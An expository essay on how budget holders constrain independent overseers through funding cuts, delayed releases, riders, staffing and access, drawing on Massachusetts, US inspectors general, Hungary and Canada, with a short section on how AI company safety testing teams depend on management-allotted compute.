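# Controlling an independent overseer through its budget and resources

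## Independent decisions, dependent funding

Governments and companies often appoint overseers to check their own conduct or other people's. Examples include state auditors, inspectors general, regulators, internal audit departments and teams that test products before sale. An overseer is usually promised independence, meaning that nobody may tell it what to conclude, but it usually depends on others for salaries, equipment and access to records. Political scientists, economists and scholars of auditing have studied how that dependence affects overseers' work. The same question now arises at companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the people who test a model for dangers often rely on money and computers that the company allots.

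In Massachusetts, the elected state auditor, Diana DiZoglio, wants to audit the state legislature, and nearly 72 per cent of voters backed a 2024 ballot law confirming that she may. Legislative leaders resist, citing the separation of powers. They decide her budget, though they do not edit her reports. On 11 February 2026, a day after she escalated the dispute, she appeared before their budget committee to discuss the next year's funding. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *With auditor's office funding on the line, DiZoglio and Legislature play nice* (2026), neither side mentioned the dispute during the session, which lasted nearly 50 minutes. Half an hour earlier, she had told an interviewer that lawmakers had been trying to retaliate for years. She believes they want her office "so anemic" that it can audit only "lighter topics".

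The figures give her limited support. The legislature raised her office's total by roughly 3 per cent in 2025, to $26.15 million. For fiscal 2027 it raised the office's main budget line from $20.20 million to $20.72 million, within $6,000 of the governor's proposal, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Office of the State Auditor Administration* budget page. These figures don't show what a less combative auditor would have received. Whether or not lawmakers have ever punished her through the budget, they could, because she needs them to approve her funding every year.

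### Principals, agents and levers

Economists analyse such relationships in terms of a principal and an agent. In the simplest version, given in Managing Research Library's *agency theory*, the agent acts on behalf of the principal, as an employee does for an employer or a lawyer for a client. The principal delegates a task to the agent and normally supplies the resources for it too. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a university guide, traces the theory to the early 1970s and describes its central problem, which is that the two sides rarely have identical goals and do not have the same information. One remedy is an overseer, a second agent who watches the first. But the overseer also has its own aims and private knowledge, so the same problem arises between it and the principal, who will want some control over the overseer as well.

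That hold can take several forms, and a principal may give up some while keeping others. For example, the US Congress placed an inspector general in each major federal department to audit it and investigate fraud and abuse. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* divides the powers over inspectors general as follows.

| Lever | What it allows a principal to do | Who holds it over an inspector general |
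|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Stop an inquiry or change its findings | The department's head may not prevent an audit, an investigation or a subpoena |
| Appointment | Choose a congenial overseer | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| Dismissal | Remove an uncongenial one | The President, who must give Congress detailed written reasons 30 days ahead |
| Mandate | Decide what the overseer may examine | Congress sets the field; the inspector general judges which inquiries within it are necessary |
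| Budget | Decide how much money, staff and equipment the overseer has | The department's head forwards a proposal to the President, who sends a budget to Congress |

Under the U.S. Code, the inspector general in the last row first sends the budget request to the official whose department the reports criticise. That official also provides the office space and equipment. As a safeguard, the President must show Congress the inspector general's own estimate beside the President's figure, and must pass on any objection that the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" the work. Congress can then restore the money but is not required to.

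How much each lever matters is hard to establish. *Agency Design and Political Control*, by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen, found "virtually no empirical scholarship" linking the structure of US agencies to their political responsiveness. An agency's structure seldom changes, so there is rarely a before and after to compare, and one agency's rulings can't be measured on the same scale as another's. The paper instead compared how agencies distribute federal money, and found that the extent of political appointments at the top affected responsiveness. This finding concerns appointments, so it does not settle what effect budgets have.

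A principal that gives up its other means of controlling an overseer often keeps control of the budget, partly because of timing. Berry and Gersen observe that legislators and presidents make most decisions about an agency's structure when they create it. Congress could give up the power to overrule an overseer in one sentence and never return to the matter. But funding runs out, so to give up control of the budget, Congress would have to set amounts for years it cannot foresee. It did not do this for inspectors general, whose authority to spend, under a 1988 provision, is effective only as far as later appropriations allow. Principals also have a legitimate reason to keep control of the budget, because somebody should check whether an overseer spends its money well.

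The inspectors general's coordinating council shows how an administration can use funding against a body it does not command. John Vecchione, a lawyer who has challenged the council, objected that it has no chain of command to the President. He also argued that the White House budget office had legal authority to cut off its funding, as the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group* reported. The budget office withheld the council's fiscal 2026 funds. The administration reversed course after pressure from Senate Republicans, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026).

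### Freedom to decide and security of funds

An overseer has decisional independence if it can choose what to examine and what to conclude without being overruled. It has financial independence if it has assured resources that the principal cannot cut, delay or attach conditions to at will. Overseers that have financial independence usually get it through protected funding, where a rule, a separate body or an endowment determines the amount or its release.

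National audit offices have long treated independence in their decisions and independence in their funding as separate matters. Their world association, INTOSAI, endorsed the Lima Declaration in 1977. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) explains that the declaration lists organisational, functional and financial independence as distinct criteria. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) put discretion over audits, freedom over the content of reports, and financial autonomy under separate principles. It states that the executive "should not control or direct the access to" an audit office's resources.

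Practice falls well short of that, especially on budgets. The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices. Ten per cent of their heads reported undue interference in their work, and 15 per cent of offices reported severe interference in the choice of audits. Forty-four per cent reported interference in the budget process, including cuts and late release of funds. If the same offices answered all three questions, at least 19 per cent reported interference in their budgets but neither of the other kinds. These are the offices' own accounts, and the questions set different thresholds ("severe" in one, any interference in another), so the size of the gap should be read with some caution. But its direction fits the formal rules, under which 74 per cent of offices must submit their budgets through the finance ministry, a part of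 the executive they audit, and only 20 per cent submit them directly to the legislature.

So decisional independence without financial independence is common. An example of the reverse would be a hospital ethics board that is funded by an endowment the hospital's director cannot touch but needs the director's approval to issue any opinion. DiZoglio's situation partly resembles this. Her funding has no such protection, but it has kept arriving, and the main fight has been over what she may examine. In June 2026 the state House backed a bill that would let her review the legislature's "administrative functions", as the House defines them, according to GBH's *Mass. House votes to set new rules for DiZoglio's audit* (2026). Limiting her mandate in this way would work just as well on an auditor with guaranteed funding.

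### Who pays the overseer

A great deal depends on whether the payer is also the party under examination.

A legislature that funds an industry regulator is a third party with no misconduct of its own in that industry to hide. It may want to know what goes on there, but it may also want low taxes or have friends among the firms. A small group of legislators can decide the funding. LSU Law's *Congressional Supervision* notes that congressional subcommittees set US agency budgets and that the rest of Congress usually adopts them without further review.

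The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gets most of its money from Congress rather than from the bodies it audits. Third Way's *Fraud Watchdogs* puts its fiscal 2024 funding at $886 million, of which Congress appropriated $812 million directly. Some of the rest came from fees that government corporations paid to be audited. For fiscal 2026, House appropriators proposed cutting the direct appropriation by 49 per cent, while the Senate would have held it level. MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul* reported that Democrats saw the White House's influence behind the House figure. If they were right, funding through Congress gave the GAO less protection from the executive than intended, because the House was not acting independently of the White House.

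A company that hires its own auditor is paying for a check on itself, so it has a direct interest in mild findings. The Massachusetts House does the same when it hires a private firm to audit its accounts each year. State Auditor Diana DiZoglio complained that the speaker is "essentially auditing himself", in remarks reported by the Daily Hampshire Gazette. The House replies that the firm is independent and that anyone can read its reports online. In November 2024 the House voted to let the state auditor pick the firm, according to WBUR's *House pitches DiZoglio on alternative legislative audit* (2024). That proposal would take the choice of auditor away from the House but would not by itself change who pays.

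However, those who fund an overseer can also benefit from its independence. A company that wants investors to trust its accounts needs an auditor they believe, and directors may badly want to know what their managers conceal. WorldCom, the US telecommunications company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2002, had an internal audit department to assess its own controls. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who investigated the fraud for the company's board, found in *Report of Investigation* that the department reported "in most respects" to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who directed the fraud. Until 2002 its duties generally excluded financial reporting, but that spring it began examining capital spending and persisted when Sullivan discouraged it. Once the board's audit committee learned of the problem, it demanded prompt attention, and the board dismissed Sullivan. The auditors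 could go to someone above the man they were checking, which many dependent overseers cannot do.

Inspectors general fall between the two structures, because their budgets pass through the department and the President before reaching Congress. Government Executive reported that the President's request for fiscal 2027 would give inspectors general in Cabinet departments 12 per cent less on average than they had in fiscal 2024, and those at Interior and Justice 28 per cent less. Congress had rejected many of the deep cuts to agencies in the previous year's request.

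### Overruling, bribery, capture and two hard cases

Resource control is power over an overseer's money, staff, equipment, computing power or access, without power over its findings. Someone who overrules an overseer changes an existing finding. For example, a minister might strike out a paragraph, and in principle somebody could compare the drafts. A budget holder affects which inquiries happen at all, through methods ranging from cuts to late payment, so there may be no draft to compare.

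Bribery gives a person a private benefit in exchange for a particular decision. A budget pays for an office's work, and the payer need not ask for anything in return. The distinction can still be disputed. GBH's *DiZoglio says lawmakers rewarded Campbell for helping stall her audit* (2025) reports DiZoglio's charge that lawmakers gave the state attorney general more funding as a reward for resisting the audit. Lawmakers said the money was for court cases against the Trump administration. The charge remains an allegation. Even if true, it describes money for an office and not for its holder, so it would be resource control rather than bribery.

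Capture is the condition of an overseer that has come to serve the interests of those it checks, not a technique for bringing that about. A dependent budget may lead to capture, but so may the hope of a later job in the industry or years of sharing its outlook. A regulator can therefore be captured despite a secure income, or stay hostile to the industry even as budget cuts eliminate its staff.

One case that tests the limits of resource control is a budget holder who economises for honest reasons and happens to weaken the overseer. In 2023 DiZoglio's office faced a budget rise of about 1 per cent while the total state budget was growing by roughly 6 to 9 per cent. She had won office partly on a promise to examine the legislature's accounts. A Senate aide told Axios that budget recommendations rest on merit and that some budget lines get no increase at all (*Spill of the Hill*, 2023). DiZoglio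 had not made the personal appeal to Senate leaders that most agency heads make.

If the aide was right, lawmakers exercised resource control, because they held the power and used it, but they did not use it to steer her. They would have been steering her if a promise to leave the legislature alone would have changed the sum. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it would have, though the payer occasionally reveals its motive. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reported that when the White House budget office withheld funds from the inspectors general's council, it accused inspectors general of having become "corrupt, partisan". Without such a statement, the overseer also has to guess at the motive and may draw the same lesson from an innocent cut as from a vindictive one, so cases with an honest motive still fall within the subject.

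The other hard case is a generous budget that is never cut. Say an overseer could do its basic job with ten people and a friendly principal pays for thirty. Twenty jobs now depend on the principal's goodwill, and the head of the office may hesitate to open an inquiry that could put them at risk. Such hesitation is an anticipated reaction, meaning that the overseer changes its conduct because of a response it expects. Beresford and colleagues found that employees in WorldCom's finance department kept quiet because they thought they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. A generous budget therefore counts as resource control whenever the principal can withdraw it at will, even if the principal doesn't intend it as control. But the larger budget also pays for twenty more people to do the checking, and an overseer with nothing to lose may be unafraid mainly because it can do so little.

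### Where AI safety teams stand

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, generally have one or more safety teams that research, test or review the risks of those models. The developer normally funds the team that checks its work. But "safety team" covers very different jobs, some of which involve no oversight.

A research group is at one end of the scale. It might study how a model arrives at its answers or develop training methods that make harmful behaviour less likely. If management halves its budget, useful and perhaps very important work may stop, but the cut removes no check on management, because the group was not checking anyone.

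An AI company's testing team measures, for example, whether a new model can help someone break into computer systems, and reports the results to the executives who will decide on release. This is oversight because the team examines the company's product and its findings may embarrass the people who want to sell it. The team decides nothing itself, and it depends on compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies need to train, run and test AI models. With too little compute, it has to run fewer or shallower tests.

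An advisory reviewer measures and also recommends for or against release. Executives can release anyway, but they are then openly overruling the reviewer, particularly if they have to record their reasons. A reviewer with a veto has the most power, since it can block a release until it is satisfied or until a higher body, such as the board, overrides the veto.

The scale measures a group's authority, not its independence. A review board may hold a formal veto while the executive in charge of the product chooses its members, sets their pay and decides how much compute they get. A research group may be completely free to publish but have no say over any release. Some teams also do two of these jobs, so a researcher who depends on management for next year's experiments also tests this year's model. Assessing testers and reviewers therefore requires asking separately who can overrule them and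 who controls their staff, money and compute.

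## The ways a budget holder can constrain an overseer

### Cutting the total

The most direct technique is to cut the overseer's budget. Hungary's Fiscal Council lost almost all of its funding within weeks of criticising the government's budget. Parliament had created the council in November 2008 to check budget plans against the country's fiscal rules and to publish its own forecasts. Kopits (2011), who had chaired the council, described its safeguards in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*. Members served nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and parliament had elected the first three unanimously. Once in office, they depended on parliament only for their yearly budget.

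In 2010 the Fidesz party came to power with a two-thirds majority, and in November its government presented a budget for 2011. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported on 8 November that Hungary's Fiscal Council had complained that the draft did not show how the government derived its main figures from its economic assumptions. The council also judged the medium-term projections grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of its request. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, describes a cut from 835 million forints to 10 million, or about $49,000. Parliament then abolished the council's staff and narrowed its duties.

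The government's stated reason was to save money. Kopits replied that distrust of Hungary's budgets was already costing the state far more in interest, and he believed the government would not tolerate criticism. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis wrote in his Mainly Macro blog post *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012) that the government had "effectively abolished" the council. The Hungarian government's *The black holes of the 2010 budget* (2010) listed the council among the bodies that had overlooked "landmines" in the previous government's last budget. The timing supports Kopits's reading, but he was a party to the dispute. By his own account, the new government also distrusted every institution it had inherited, so it might have moved against the council even without its criticism.

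The council survived with an unpaid, part-time chairman and two members who already ran the central bank and the state audit office. It could still advise parliament to pass or reject a budget, but it no longer had staff to work out which to recommend. During the debate on the 2010 budget, the old council's staff had picked about 300 of some 1,400 proposed amendments and calculated within three days that the great majority broke a fiscal rule.

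### What a smaller cut removes

Most cuts leave an overseer able to do part of its work. Suppose a team is responsible for 100 systems, 5 of which are faulty, and can afford to examine 20. It picks them at random and recognises any fault it meets. It misses every fault only if all five faulty systems are among the 80 it leaves unexamined, and the chance of that is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

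The team therefore finds at least one fault with a probability of 68 per cent. If a cut reduces it to 12 examinations, leaving 88 systems unexamined, the probability falls to 48 per cent. The team is then slightly more likely than not to report finding nothing wrong. Its report would be accurate about the 12 systems, and nobody would have altered a finding.

A budget cut can reduce the team's work by a much larger percentage than its funding. If half of the budget goes on rent, accounts and other fixed costs, a 20 per cent cut in the total removes 40 per cent of what the team can spend on examinations, reducing them from 20 to 12. Real teams seldom choose examinations at random, though, and one with good leads would drop the least promising first and lose less than this calculation implies.

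### Granting money and releasing it

In Hungary, parliament both set the council's budget and cut it. In the United States, Congress grants money and the executive releases it, so the executive can hold back money that Congress has granted an overseer. Congress usually votes a lump sum for each budget account. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must then "apportion" the money by making set amounts available for set periods or purposes.

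In *Political Control and the Presidential Spending Power*, Lewis used a 2014 survey of political appointees and career executives in more than 200 agencies to study presidents' influence over spending after Congress has voted. He found that presidents had more influence in agencies that handled their priorities, shared their views or had a structure that made them easier to direct. The survey measured executives' perceptions, and the study was not about overseers. But the pattern suggests that much of a president's influence depends on cooperation inside the agency, which an independent-minded inspector general may refuse, although apportionment doesn't require the overseer's cooperation.

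The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold funds. He may delay spending within a fiscal year if he explains the delay to Congress. To cancel spending, he must ask Congress, and the executive must release the money if Congress has not agreed within 45 days of session. Lewis notes that officials have read the law narrowly, as covering only actions that stop spending directly. Slow hiring of enforcement staff also leaves money unspent, but the law generally does not cover it.

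Courts offer limited help. According to Bagenstos, in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, they have often declined to rule on whether the executive obeyed spending limits, and plaintiffs struggle to show that they have a right to sue. Enforcement has relied on Congress to punish disobedience in the next year's budget, but Bagenstos argues that Congress has largely stopped doing so.

### Withholding money already granted

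The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains the staff of inspectors general, hosts many of their websites and reviews allegations against the inspectors general themselves. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* sets out a planned budget of $22.5 million, of which only $1.85 million would come directly from Congress. The rest would come from CIGIE's 72 member offices and from training fees. But CIGIE cannot spend any of this money until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions it.

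On 26 September 2025, five days before the fiscal year began, OMB told the council that it would not do so. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reported that the council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told lawmakers this was a policy decision made "despite funds currently being available". The websites of at least 15 inspectors general went offline, along with their whistleblower hotlines.

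OMB publicly accused inspectors general of corruption, but its staff gave Senate offices a milder reason, saying that the decision might be part of a review of the council's work. In a letter of 29 September, Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, replied that OMB could review the council while it stayed open, and asked what legal authority OMB was relying on. Two House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025), called the withholding illegal and said that 28 inspectors general's offices relied on the council for essential support. The Daily Herald reported that some conservatives outside the White House had also objected to the council, especially after its Integrity Committee made allegations against Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security, whom President Trump had nominated in his first term.

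OMB soon released $5 million for the council's pandemic fraud committee, but the council itself waited until 18 November, when OMB (2025) released $4.287 million from an account holding $27.6 million. The council could still receive the rest later, because its money does not expire at the end of a year. It lost seven weeks of normal work, during which some inspectors general set up temporary websites, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

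In the summer of 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council and transfer its duties to OMB, the office that had withheld the council's funding. American Oversight, which opposes the bill, reported in September that the full House had not yet scheduled a vote (*Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). Supporters have a nonpartisan argument for the bill. They cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the council often missed requirements when investigating allegations against inspectors general, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

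Slow release of funds does not by itself show that an administration is singling out an overseer. Lieberman (2026), in *White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education*, found that 31 education programmes received their full 2026 amounts more than four months after Congress approved them. Under earlier presidents, OMB had made most apportionments within a month and a half. In the council's case, the evidence of targeting is OMB's public statement.

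### Short and uncertain funding

The money released in November was available only until 30 January 2026, about ten weeks. An office with ten weeks of funding can pay its current staff, but it can't responsibly hire an investigator for an 18-month inquiry or sign a year-long software contract. Short-term funding therefore does the most harm to long inquiries, which often examine large, well-defended programmes. It also gives the budget holder frequent chances to respond to what the overseer does, and the overseer may soften its work in anticipation.

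OpenOMB republishes OMB's files, and its *Inspectors General Council Fund* shows how OMB released the rest of the year's money. OMB's second release added about $3.07 million for the second quarter. By the fourth version of the file, the council had $5.2 million, $3.5 million, $3.4 million and $2.2 million for the four quarters. The fourth-quarter amount had not appeared in the third version. For fiscal 2025, OMB had divided the money by activity, not by quarter.

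In Canada the uncertainty concerned a promised increase. Kevin Page became the country's first Parliamentary Budget Officer in March 2008, responsible for giving parliament independent analysis of public finances. His office was part of the Library of Parliament, according to a joint committee report published by the Parliament of Canada, and its money came through the Library. Page later testified, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that he had expected C$1.8 million in his first year and C$2.8 million in his second.

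During the 2008 election campaign, Page published an estimate that the war in Afghanistan would cost Canada C$18 billion. He was reprimanded, and opposition parties promised to defend him, according to *Opposition parties defend Page's independence* in Maclean's. On 17 January 2009, he emailed the opposition leaders about "significant challenges" to his independence and resources. Maclean's published the email in *PBOWatch* (2009). His budget increase did not come on time, although members of parliament were sending him more requests.

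The Parliamentary Librarian, William Young, gave a different account. The Parliament of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Joint Committee for the Library of Parliament* (2009) record that he and Page both appeared before the joint committee on 14 May. In later testimony, Young said that he supported Page's work and that the Library could use more than C$1.8 million for it. But he did not want to pre-empt the committee's decisions, and Page had been running a budget beyond the funding available. Kopits lists Canada among the countries where a government cut or threatened a fiscal watchdog's funding in response to criticism. The sequence of events fits this, but the Library and the Speakers of the two houses stood between the government and Page's budget, and the testimony does not establish that ministers blocked the money.

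By December 2009 Young was ready to request the full C$2.8 million for 2010, according to Support the OPBO's *Budget for 2010 looking good* (2009), a supporters' blog relaying a *Hill Times* report. By then, Page had spent most of a second year without knowing whether he could afford the office he had planned.

### Earmarks and prohibitions

A budget holder can also restrict how money is used without changing the total. An earmark reserves money for one purpose. A rider is a condition that legislators attach to a spending law. It may forbid an activity, cap what an agency spends on it or require something in return for the money. A broadly worded 1999 rider, which Bagenstos quotes, barred the use of funds "in this Act or any other Act" to support certain public housing. A court held that even this ban expired with the fiscal year, because courts presume that conditions in a spending law last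 only as long as the money does. So legislators normally have to renew a rider each year, when they can also offer to drop it.

A rider aimed at an overseer could forbid it to spend money on auditing a named programme. The overseer's mandate would still cover the programme, but it could not lawfully pay anyone to examine it. In the earlier example of the team with 100 systems, suppose a rider puts 25 of them off limits, including three of the five faulty ones. The team still examines 20 systems, now chosen from the remaining 75, and has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. The rider reduces that chance slightly more than losing 40 per cent of the examinations would, without cutting the team's budget.

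Appropriations committees can also use riders to punish agencies that ignore their instructions. Lewis quotes the budget scholar Allen Schick, who lists tough spending limits among the penalties, along with cuts to favoured programmes and to an offending official's staff.

The budget of the inspectors general's council shows how an earmark can make funding look healthier than it is. The council asked Congress for $1.85 million in direct funding for 2026 and received $5.45 million, but according to OpenOMB, $4.6 million of that was for data analysis tools and had to go to the pandemic fraud committee. Including this money, OMB made about $19.0 million available in 2026, almost the same as in 2025. Excluding the sums set aside for data analysis, the amount fell from $18.8 million to $14.4 million, or nearly a quarter. The real drop is somewhat smaller because the council's 2025 administrative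 money also covered some data analysis. The yearly totals do not show this drop, but nothing suggests that Congress meant the earmark as a constraint.

### Refusing staff, equipment and access

Money helps an overseer only if the overseer can turn it into people, tools and information. Piper, in *Weakening the watchdogs*, notes that a US administration cannot cut inspectors general's budgets without Congress but can shrink their staffs by itself. It can lay people off, pay them to leave or keep vacancies open. By May 2026 the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). Congress had not cut these offices' average funding since fiscal 2024. E&E News' *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* reported that Congress was moving to keep 2026 spending roughly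 level at several energy and environmental watchdogs.

The Treasury's inspector general lost nearly a third of its staff. House Democrats attributed losses there and elsewhere to layoffs and a scheme that gave federal workers months of paid leave if they resigned, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). The scheme was open to workers across the government, so these departures do not prove that anyone set out to weaken oversight, but they reduce an office's capacity whatever the motive. The Partnership counted 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than usual in the first half of fiscal 2026, although a 43-day government shutdown in that period may explain part of the drop.

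Equipment and outside expertise are easy to overlook because they take up a small part of most budgets. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would end $8.1 million of contracted support for the Homeland Security inspector general, including digital forensics and cybersecurity testing, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. Without forensic help, an investigator may have the right to seize a computer but be unable to find out what is on it. Managers at an AI company can similarly constrain a safety team by refusing its requests for compute, as OpenAI's reportedly did.

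The body under examination can also withhold information. Hungarian law required public institutions to give the Fiscal Council data within two weeks, yet Kopits reports that officials withheld some of what it requested. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes a March 2026 letter in which Cuffari told Congress that his department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. Both overseers had the legal power to request information but needed someone else to enforce their requests.

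### Enlarging the mandate

An overseer with a steady budget becomes weaker if it has much more to oversee. A 2025 law gave the Department of Homeland Security more than $190 billion on top of its normal yearly funding. The White House then proposed raising the department's budget by 5.7 per cent, to $118.4 billion, for 2027, while cutting 85 posts and nearly $22 million from its inspector general. The administration described part of the saving as a shift from contractors to a "limited federal workforce", and its budget documents acknowledged that the staff cuts would affect the office's capacity for oversight. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a think tank, argued that the inspector general's budget should grow in proportion to the department's. Congress could reject the White House's proposal.

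The effect is harder to notice than that of a cut. Suppose the team from the earlier example becomes responsible for 200 systems, 10 of them faulty, but can still examine only 20. Its chance of finding at least one fault falls only from 68 to 66 per cent, and on average it still finds one. But the average number of faults it misses rises from four to nine. Anyone who judged the team by its published findings would think it was performing as well as before.

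Legislators can enlarge an overseer's mandate and fund the extra work. When Congress extended the pandemic fraud committee's life in 2025 and widened its jurisdiction, it added $88 million, as Collins and Grassley noted in their letter. An overseer whose mandate grows without such money may find it hard to complain about gaining powers it once asked for.

### What outsiders can see

Cuts to the total budget and riders are the easiest constraints for outsiders to see, because legislators have to enact them in public. US inspectors general also have a right to object on record, and Piper found that the Transportation Department's inspector general used it over a proposed 13 per cent cut. An unfunded increase in the mandate is public too, but readers will notice it only if they compare the overseer's budget with that of the body it oversees.

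The public can see OMB's releases of money only because Congress required OMB to publish them, after the first Trump administration withheld military aid to Ukraine. Journalists and researchers can now follow each release to the dollar. But the executive branch must publish the releases itself, and Bagenstos writes that the second Trump administration refused to comply. Private companies have no comparable duty to publish how they divide money among their teams.

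Transfers of money within a single account are harder to detect. Lewis notes that no database tracks them and that congressional committees often do not know about them. Investigators learned that the National Weather Service had illegally shifted funds between accounts only because someone left an anonymous tip on a hotline. Personnel statistics show how many people an office employs, but not which vacancies its head asked to fill or who refused. The public usually learns that an overseer was refused data only if the overseer complains, and complaining may damage a relationship it needs for its next request.

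Sometimes even the overseer does not know who is withholding its funding. When a member of parliament asked Page whether the Library or the government was holding back his money, he replied that he would "very much like to get a firm answer" himself.

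## How the threat of a cut works, and what holds it back

Page could at least see that his promised increase had not come. Other overseers receive every payment on time but still adjust their work to suit the payer because they are thinking about next year's budget.

### Anticipated reactions

Such adjustments are anticipated reactions, which Carl Friedrich's *Man and His Government* discusses in its chapter on influence. They are better described as influence than as command. Suppose an auditor drops an inquiry into legislators' expenses because she expects them to cut her budget over it. Her belief is enough to stop the inquiry, even if the legislators never learn that she considered it and would not have punished her.

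Overseers can also soften an inquiry they do carry out. They can publish after the budget vote, move a finding from the summary to an appendix, or describe a failure as a "challenge". An honest reviewer might do any of these for professional reasons, such as thin evidence. So even someone who has read the drafts may be unable to tell whether the evidence or the budget made the overseer cautious, and the overseer may not be sure either.

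### A model of the choice to soften

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate which features of a threat matter. In it, an overseer has an unwelcome finding and can report it in full or soften it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | What the overseer gains by reporting in full instead of softening | Varies by finding |
| B | Next year's budget without a cut | 10 |
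| c | Share of the budget that a cut removes | 0.3 |
| p | Chance of a cut after a full report | 0.5 |
| q | Chance of a cut after a softened report | 0.1 |
| d | Discount factor, the weight the overseer gives next year relative to this year | 0.9 |
| v | Value to the overseer of each unit of budget | 1 |

A cut would take 3 units. After a full report the overseer expects to lose 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units, and after a softened one 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units. Candour therefore costs it 1.2 units of next year's money, worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 today. In general, the overseer softens if:

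d(p − q)cBv > m

With these numbers, it softens if m is below 1.08 and reports in full if m is above 1.08.

The strength of the threat depends on the difference between p and q, not on how often the principal cuts budgets. If the principal is equally likely to cut after either report, the left side is zero and the overseer has no reason to soften its report. If Hungary's fiscal council had expected the new government to cut its funding whatever it published, it would have had nothing to gain by holding back criticism.

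Both probabilities are the overseer's beliefs, and they can be wrong. If the overseer mistakes the principal's innocent cut for punishment, p may rise from 0.5 to 0.7, which raises the threshold from 1.08 to 1.62 and makes the principal more intimidating than it meant to be. Rewards work the same way. If softening a report makes a 30 per cent budget increase 40 percentage points more likely, the threshold is again 1.08.

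The example also assumes that a cut lasts one year. Officials often start from last year's figure when they set a budget, so a cut may persist. If it were permanent, the overseer would lose the same sum every year, and the discount factor of 0.9 would be replaced by the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which equals 9. The threshold would then be 10.8, ten times as high. A head of office who had three years left after the current one, and cared about nothing beyond them, would have a threshold of about 2.9. One in the final year would have no reason to soften.

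### Overseers who care only about the mission

An overseer that cares nothing for salary or prestige may still soften its reports, because v can stand for other things. Suppose each unit of budget pays for one inquiry, and the overseer cares only about the good its inquiries do. An average inquiry is worth 1 if the overseer reports it in full. The cut would then eliminate three future inquiries, and the arithmetic is the same as before. The overseer will soften any report if doing so sacrifices less than 1.08, slightly more than the value of an average inquiry. It reports only its most important findings in full, and it can sincerely say that it is preserving its capacity to pursue them.

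One weakness in this reasoning is that the overseer will face the same choice next year. If softening destroys 60 per cent of a report's value, an overseer that expects to be candid later will soften an average report now, giving up 0.6 to protect 1.08. But if it expects to soften all its later reports too, each future inquiry is worth only 0.4, and the protected capacity is worth 1.08 × 0.4 = 0.43. That is less than the 0.6 it would give up, so it does better to be candid now. Heavy softening therefore makes sense only for an overseer that expects to be candid later.

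Mild softening does not run into this problem. If it destroys only 30 per cent of a report's value, softened future inquiries are still worth 0.7 each, so the overseer gives up 0.3 to protect about 0.76. It can do this every year. For an overseer devoted to its mission, the more likely result of a threat is therefore a long series of slightly weakened reports. The model also leaves out one reason to resist, which is that giving in may teach the principal that threats work and so lead to more of them.

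### Who takes the job and who keeps it

The model treats the overseer as one person with fixed values, but an office has many people, and over the years the threat of a cut can change who works there. Investigators who care most about full reports will find the work most frustrating if their office softens its reports. They are also more likely to leave, or not to apply.

Small differences in who leaves and who joins can make an office more cautious over time, even if no investigator changes their mind. Suppose an office starts with equal numbers of bold and cautious investigators, and each year 20 per cent of the bold ones leave, against 10 per cent of the cautious ones. Even if half of all new recruits are bold, the bold share of the staff will gradually fall to a third. If the office's reputation puts bold applicants off, so that they make up only a quarter of recruits, their share of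 the staff will fall to about 14 per cent.

This effect is slower than anticipated reaction but harder to reverse. If the principal gave up control of the budget, people who had been softening their work out of fear could stop at once, but people who had joined because they preferred quiet work would carry on as before. The head of the office matters most, and the way the head is chosen can work against the budget holder. Massachusetts lawmakers, for example, face an elected auditor with a high m whom they did not pick.

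### Weingast and Moran on rare punishment

The political economists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that an overseer may not be free even if its budget holder hardly ever punishes it. Their 1983 paper, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, examined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law and depends on Congress for its budget. They had given a shorter account in a 1982 magazine article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*.

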